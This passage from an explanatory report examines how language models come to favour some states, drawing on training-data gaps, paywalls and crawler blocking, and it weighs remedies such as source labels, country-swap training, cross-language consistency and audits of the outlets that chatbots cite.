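Reweighting can't help if the corpus never included the other side's account. Independent newspapers often put their articles behind paywalls, which keep most crawlers out, while state outlets often publish for free. Waight and colleagues suggest this difference is partly because state-owned media haven't faced the financial pressures that have weakened the press in democracies.

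Many news sites also turn crawlers away, mainly with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figure for reputable sites was 23%. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in the first 2020 release of FineWeb, a training corpus, and 0.26% in a 2025 release. A developer could restore the old share by using each remaining document from these outlets about 1.8 times, but this wouldn't bring back the outlets that had left.

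Both studies took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, and neither examined state media separately. Li and colleagues found that pages from independent public broadcasters fell much more sharply in late 2024 than pages from controlled outlets, which is more direct evidence that blocking leaves freely available state media over-represented.

A developer can pay for some of the missing journalism. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti name six newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal*, *Bild* and *Le Monde*, that admit OpenAI's crawlers but bar others, and they attribute this to licensing agreements. Smaller developers may not be able to afford such agreements. All six newspapers are American, British, German or French, so licensing them would add independent reporting but also give more weight to what Western editors consider news.

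Translating local reporting could fill other gaps. When Li and colleagues grouped facts from Russian and Ukrainian state media by topic, more than 1,100 of the 1,476 English topics contained facts only from Russian outlets. In the countries' own languages, 236 of 247 topics contained facts from both. Translating the Ukrainian articles into English would therefore add a second account of many events, but only a government's account unless the developer also translated independent newspapers. The translator would also have to make choices, such as whether to call the temple in a Khmer report "Ta Mone Thom" or "Ta Muen". The developer's quality filter might then delete the translations, since such filters often target poor machine translation.

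A developer could also add documents that set several countries' versions side by side, as Bernama's article did for the first day of the Thai-Cambodian clash. Li and colleagues tested a similar approach without training, by giving models state-media articles about disputed territories to consult. The models' answers varied less between languages when the articles came from all the claimants' state media than when they came only from the country whose language was used in the question. But the answers based on the pooled articles also agreed least with Wikipedia about whose territory it was. Side-by-side accounts may therefore make a model more consistent without making it more accurate.

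Models may respond differently to articles they train on. Tice and colleagues' experiment with text about AI systems suggests that adding even a small amount of text to the training data can matter, but nobody appears to have tried this with balanced accounts of international disputes. Anyone who tries it will have to decide which disputes deserve two versions, because giving both sides equal space can mislead readers when the facts clearly support one side.

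### Labelling text with its source

The fourth intervention keeps all the text but adds the source's name to the start of each document. If "Cambodian troops fired first" always follows the name of the Thai News Agency, a model can learn to predict the claim from the source. In principle, training then raises the claim's probability less in contexts where that name doesn't appear.

Most research on such labels is about training speed. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the site's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. Without that final stage, the model does worse when a user's prompt has no label. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while labels for quality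 or topic did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) finds that other labels can help if they are detailed enough, but that combining two useful kinds adds no further benefit.

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) is more relevant to slant. The researchers trained models from scratch on English-language news, some with each article's web address, country and continent placed before the text and some without. They asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and measured how often a model's preferred answer switched correctly when the country in the prompt changed. Both kinds of model received the country in the prompt, so only the training differed.

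| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

The gains are small, and the researchers did not repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. In a separate measure of how well the models predicted news text, most of the benefit came from the web address alone, which a developer can record without deciding whether an outlet is state-controlled. Models that had seen no news from a continent predicted its news worse, and labels did not make up for the missing text.

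The test's questions about politics and government all had settled answers, so it did not cover disputed events. It also did not measure favourability towards countries. The skill that Mukherjee and colleagues measured could even be harmful for disputed events. A model should change its answer about the census when the country changes, but if it did the same for Crimea, Russian users would read that Crimea belongs to Russia and Ukrainian users would read that it belongs to Ukraine.

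Labels based on web addresses also give the wrong source for copied text. A scripted article on a machinery manufacturer's site would be labeled with the manufacturer's name, so a developer would have to combine labels with text matching to identify the real source.

A fairly cheap test would be to repeat the Llama 2 experiment, adding a line before each scripted article to name the Chinese government as its author. The researcher would finish the training on unlabelled text from other sources, then ask the same questions about China without any label. For comparison, the researcher would train and question a second model in the same way, but without the added line. If the labelled model's answers were clearly less favourable to China than the second model's, the labels would have kept some of the slant from spreading.

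## Reducing slant after pretraining without adopting one state's view

If a developer cannot fix the training text, or fixes it and finds that the model still prefers some countries, the remaining options are to change the prompt, train the model further, or check its answers before anyone relies on them. All three require deciding what a neutral answer would be.

### Asking the model to be neutral

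The simplest measure is to instruct the model to be neutral. Bladon and Bent tried this on Qwen 2.5's chat model, which had strongly favoured China when forced to choose between countries, by telling it to "answer as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved." When they asked which country had acted more justifiably, the log-odds of naming China fell from +3.09 (odds of about 22 to 1) to +1.37 (about 4 to 1). When they asked which had acted less justifiably, the log-odds of naming China rose from −3.11 to −1.99, so the model still favoured China by about 7 to 1.

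Half the difference between the two scores measures the preference, excluding any general tendency to name or avoid China. The instruction reduced this value from 3.10 to 1.68, a drop of a little less than half. The chat models' prompts already included a vaguer hint, a sentence saying that both sides had valid perspectives, but it had much less effect. Deleting it changed the scores of Qwen and Mistral by at most 0.3.

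Salnikov and colleagues had models choose between two countries' accounts of historical events. They then added a sentence to the prompt that asked for an unbiased answer and told the models not to rely on stereotypes. Each model gave 42 answers about events involving the United States and China, and no model's count for either country changed by more than two when the sentence was added. GPT-4o-mini, for example, chose the American account 35 times with the sentence and 34 times without it.

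The same models had nearly always obeyed an instruction to answer as Chinese patriots. That instruction specifies which account to choose, while an instruction to be unbiased does not. A model that has learned to treat the American account as correct can give that account as its unbiased answer. More specific instructions may work better. When Abboud and colleagues told Qwen3.5-122B to assume that the facts in a scenario were accurate, its measured unevenness between countries fell by about a fifth.

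### Rewarding the same answer when the names change

Further training can go deeper than a prompt because it changes the model's weights. One option is to write each dispute in two versions with the country names swapped, and penalise the model when its judgments differ. If the model rates the severity of an attack from 1 to 10, the reward could be

reward = quality − λ × (s₁ − s₂)²

where s₁ is the rating when Thailand attacks Cambodia, s₂ is the rating when Cambodia attacks Thailand, and λ sets the cost of unevenness. With λ = 0.1, ratings of 9 and 6 cost the model 0.9, while two ratings of 7 cost nothing. The quality term matters because a model that refused every question would otherwise get a perfect score.

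The disputes used in training would have to vary widely. In Bladon and Bent's test, Qwen's preference for China was +4.39 against Japan and +4.34 against the United States, but only +0.78 against Indonesia. By topic, it ranged from +0.54 for disputes over technology exports to +4.95 for disputes over sovereignty. Training Qwen only on Chinese and Indonesian export controls might therefore leave most of the preference in place. The developer should also test the model on country names that never appeared in training, since Qwen scored the invented countries "Zhaodong" and "Bretherland" at +0.88 and −1.03.

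Swapping country names causes errors when the right answer depends on the country. Suppose one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes 40% of the drafts on some subject and another vetoes 2%. A well-informed model would predict those rates. A strong penalty for treating the two differently would push both predictions towards 21%, which is wrong by 19 percentage points for each country. Choi and colleagues raise a similar objection, citing research in which enforcing equal treatment made models less realistic. They also argue that states, unlike individual people, have little moral claim to equal treatment.

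Training a model to give the same answer when country names are swapped suits questions where the prompt contains every relevant fact, such as whether a described air strike was lawful. Predictions should instead reflect each country's record. Advice needs both methods, because advising on a strike means judging its legality, whoever launches it, and estimating the risk that the country it hits will retaliate. Developers would also have to check that a model trained to ignore names in legal questions doesn't start ignoring them in predictions, or stop objecting when a user describes a Ukrainian march on Moscow as a real event.

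### The same answer in every language

A developer can use the same kind of penalty to make a model's answers match across languages. People on two sides of a border would then get the same account of a war. But the penalty disappears whenever the answers agree, even if they agree on a strongly slanted position.

Bladon and Bent's results show how this could happen. They varied the language of the scenario and the language of the question separately, and scored how much the model favoured China in each combination.

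| Scenario / question | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| English / English | +3.09 | −3.02 |
| English / Chinese | +2.40 | −1.09 |
| Chinese / English | +2.52 | −0.03 |
| Chinese / Chinese | +1.86 | −0.07 |

A developer who treated the English answers as the standard would move Qwen's score in Chinese from +1.86 to +3.09, and Mistral's from −0.07 to −3.02. Both models would become consistent across languages but end up further from zero. (Mistral's English scores are uncertain, because the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.09.) An audit that only compared languages would then miss the slant. DeepSeek V4 Pro is already close to being consistent but slanted, with strongly pro-China answers in both languages.

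The table also suggests that the training should mix languages within a prompt. Bladon and Bent conclude that the scenario's language accounts for nearly all of the change in Mistral's score, yet switching only the question to Chinese moved the score by almost 2. An official in Bangkok might well paste in an English news report and ask about it in Thai.

Some differences between a model's answers in different languages are worth keeping. A Thai reader will look for "Ta Muen" temple and a Cambodian reader for "Ta Mone Thom". Requiring the same single name in every language would impose one state's name on both readers, while an answer that gives both names would serve either reader.

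### Saying who makes each claim

Another approach is to train the model to name the source of each disputed claim. If asked who started the clash of 24 July 2025, it would answer that the Thai army says Cambodian soldiers fired first, that Cambodia's defence ministry says Thai soldiers did, and that no independent investigation has settled the matter. Readers can check this attribution because it appears in the answer, unlike a source label in pretraining. In preference training, raters could mark down answers that misreport a government's claim, or that use "confirmed" for one side's claims and "alleged" for the other's.

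Naming the claimants doesn't guarantee an even-handed judgment, however. In one version of their test, Salnikov and colleagues told the models which country each account came from. On events between the United States and China, these labels cut the share of answers in which GigaChat-Max chose the American account from 71% to 14%, and the model mostly called the two accounts equally correct. But on events between Britain and the United States, the labels raised GPT-4o-mini's choice of the American account from 76% to 91%. The labels were in the prompt, so the test doesn't show what training on attributed answers would do.

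Attribution can also mislead when the facts are clear. "Ukraine says that Russia invaded in 2022" is accurate, but it makes an established fact sound like one party's allegation. The model would need to state such facts directly, and the developer would have to decide which facts are established. Attribution also favours governments, because ministries issue statements that a model can quote, while villagers who fled shelling usually do not.

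### Neutral by what standard?

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) argues that objectivity is too incoherent to guide developers. He points out that requiring accuracy isn't enough either, because a model can deceive people using only true statements. Training a model to leave people's beliefs unchanged would be worse, since it might lie to stop someone from changing their mind.

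A single question, such as whether Thailand was entitled to use force on the morning of the clash, can show how the available standards differ. Equal treatment requires the model to give the same answer about Thailand that it would give about Cambodia if Cambodia had done the same thing. This standard is the easiest to test, and it guarantees that a small state gets the same legal analysis as a large one. But it also helps states with bad records, because a government that has staged several attacks and blamed its neighbour each time would get as much benefit of the doubt the next time as one that has never done so.

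A standard based on recorded conduct would take states' history into account. Choi and colleagues argue that it suits international relations because states pursue their own interests, some more selfishly than others, so a useful model has to describe them as they are. But the record favours states that act in secret or through proxies, and compiling it requires judgment. Choi and colleagues ruled out expert ratings of countries because experts disagree, and used votes instead. They then used a language model to classify each draft resolution by the Security Council function it concerned, so their baseline for detecting slant in models depends partly on a model's output.

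International law is a more plausible common ground, since nearly every state has accepted the UN Charter, which bans the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. In the temple case, a model could explain that Thailand's right to respond depends on whether Cambodia attacked first, without deciding whether it did. The institutions that apply the law are less neutral than its text. Russia vetoed the Security Council's draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so a model that relied only on adopted Council resolutions would have no condemnation to cite. The General Assembly condemned the invasion a few days later, with 141 votes in favour.

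Recommending a particular institution to settle a dispute can favour one side. In June 2025 Cambodia asked the International Court of Justice to rule on the temple and other disputed sites. Thailand doesn't accept the court's jurisdiction and prefers direct talks. A model that recommended taking the case to the court would support Cambodia's position, even if the advice might sound neutral to an outsider.

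Stray's own proposal, which he calls "maximum equal approval", relies on the range of opinion. A good answer is one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval on both sides. Suppose 85% of Thai raters and 10% of Cambodian raters approve of an answer that blames Cambodia, 60% of each group approve of one that sets out both governments' claims, and 45% of each approve of a bare list of undisputed facts. The answer with both claims is best by this standard because the two groups approve of it equally and at a higher rate than the list.

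This standard doesn't require the developer to know what happened at the temple, and the people affected can judge the result. But it rewards a side for being hard to satisfy. If a government persuaded its citizens that any mention of the other side's claims was an insult, their approval of the balanced answer would fall, and restoring equal approval would mean moving the answer towards that government's version. Asking only well-informed people would help, but someone has to choose them, and experts in some countries risk their jobs by disagreeing with the state.

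The last standard is the user's own institution. A Thai diplomat works for Thailand and can reasonably want advice that serves Thai interests. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* supports this kind of deference in general, arguing that if OpenAI trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would be ruling on moral questions for everyone. But this standard openly adopts one state's view, so it should apply only to the user's goals. The Thai ministry can set the goal of keeping control of the temple. The model should still give Thai and Cambodian diplomats the same estimate of who fired first, or of whether Cambodia will attack again, and a biased estimate would serve the Thai ministry badly too.

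The suitable standard depends on the question. A model can judge a described act by the same criteria whichever state committed it, predict a state's behavior from its recorded conduct, and take a policy's aims from the user's institution. For a disputed event, it can report the range of opinion and the law that would apply under each version of the facts. If developers published these choices, users could see which standard had produced an answer.

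### What developers and governments require

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out the new version's five underlying values. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model may take a side if a user asks, but should otherwise approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the order of authority among instructions essentially unchanged.

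These rules don't name a state that the model should favour, but applying them can require judgments about states. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version, which called for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". In the border clash, someone has to decide whether a state news agency is a reliable source and whether the views of a small country's government are significant.

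Anthropic released a test of even-handedness in November 2025. It pairs requests from opposite sides of a political argument and compares how fully and how well a model responds to each. The method resembles a country swap, but the test focuses on American politics, so a good score is weak evidence about how the model treats Cambodia.

In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 restricts federal agencies to buying language models that don't favour "ideological dogmas". According to FDD, the Office of Management and Budget followed in December with a memo that lets agencies ask vendors for features that show the sources of a model's outputs, and for information about how the vendors test for bias. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to make their contracts comply. The order governs only what agencies buy. It takes no position on foreign states, but it isn't neutral about domestic politics,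 because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such dogma.

China's rules prescribe political content directly. The interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require providers of services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that undermines national unity, which covers arguments for Taiwan's independence. The same article also requires providers to prevent discrimination on grounds including nationality. A chatbot could therefore have to treat Thai and Cambodian users alike but be unable to discuss Taiwan's status impartially.

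The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template asks for the most heavily used web domains. This rule doesn't impose a view on how a model should answer, but it reveals little about slant, since a list of domains won't show scripted articles that other sites have copied.

### Checks for crisis advice

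A foreign ministry couldn't use any of these rules to decide whether to trust a particular recommendation. As a precaution, it could ask several models and show officials all the answers, including those that disagree. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, for example, GLM-4.7 recommended nuclear options to North Korea about four times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An official who saw only one model's answers wouldn't know how much the advice depended on the choice of model. But both models recommended nuclear options more often to North Korea than to the United States, so agreement among models can't rule out a shared bias.

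Each model should also answer more than once, since its advice can change between runs. A summary that reports the most common recommendation should include how often the model gave it and the recommendations from the other runs.

An advisory system could run a country swap in each consultation. It would prompt the model for advice about the real crisis, then repeat the prompt with invented country names and the same military and legal facts. If the recommendation changed, the system would report the change to the official seeking advice and prompt the model to list the additional facts about the real countries it had used. Some of those facts might be important, such as an alliance the original prompt had left out. If the model could list none, the official would have a reason to distrust the advice.

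Published audits would help ministries choose a model. They should report results separately for each pair of countries, topic and language, because an average can hide differences as large as those in Qwen's preferences. They should also vary the wording of their questions. In Bladon and Bent's test, three other ways of asking who was right changed the size of Qwen's and Mistral's preferences by up to about 30%, but never reversed them.

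The audit has to test the product people use. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) shows one way to do this, in a Princeton audit of election information. The researchers had 160 American users put the same questions to ChatGPT in their own accounts, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Judges from Anthropic and OpenAI rated each answer's partisan slant from −3 to +3. A similar audit of country bias could show whether a chatbot's account of a war changes when its memory includes where the user works.

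### Which outlets a searching model cites

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so their sources can be slanted even when their training isn't. FDD tested this in October and November 2025 with questions about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan. Its researchers used the ordinary chat versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and ended every prompt with "Cite your sources." By FDD's count, 57% of the responses cited at least one state-aligned outlet.

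That figure depends heavily on the list of outlets. FDD, which campaigns for a tougher American policy towards rival governments, presents the results as evidence that chatbots cite propaganda aligned with the interests of US adversaries. But the most prominent outlet in its findings is Qatar's Al Jazeera, and another is Turkey's Anadolu Agency, both from countries allied with the US. The list also includes Singapore's Channel News Asia.

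About two-thirds of the questions were deliberately slanted, such as one asking how Ukraine had persecuted Russian speakers, so the 57% doesn't describe ordinary use. FDD also writes that the models directed users to Al Jazeera "52 percent of the time", with 228 citations in total. But three models answering the 171 questions it lists would give about 513 answers, and 228 citations could appear in at most 44% of those. The 52% may instead be the share of questions for which at least one model cited Al Jazeera.

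FDD's comparison of the same models through the chat page and the programming interface is useful whatever one thinks of the list. Through the programming interface, the share of Gaza questions answered with an Al Jazeera citation fell from 70% to 45%, and citations of Anadolu on neutral Gaza questions fell from 14 to 2. FDD couldn't explain the gap, but it means an automated audit could badly misjudge what an official sees on screen. An auditor also can't leave the classification to a model. When asked to pick out the state-aligned outlets among the sources, Claude missed Iran's Press TV and added a Cuban agency that wasn't on the list it had received.

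A citation also doesn't show that the answer adopted the outlet's view. FDD found that the answers were often more moderate than the articles they cited. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza, while the figures in its sources' headlines were 70% and 81%. FDD treats this as a factual conflict, but those figures included "no-go zones" and areas under displacement orders, which aren't necessarily under military control.

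Some questions call for state media. FDD's list includes "What are Russia's stated justifications for the invasion?", and a Russian government outlet is a reasonable source for that. A better audit would record what each citation supports. If a model cites Cambodia's state news agency for what the Cambodian defence ministry said about 24 July, the source fits the claim. If it cites only that agency for the statement that Thailand fired first, the audit should count that as a fault, as it should when the only source is Thai.
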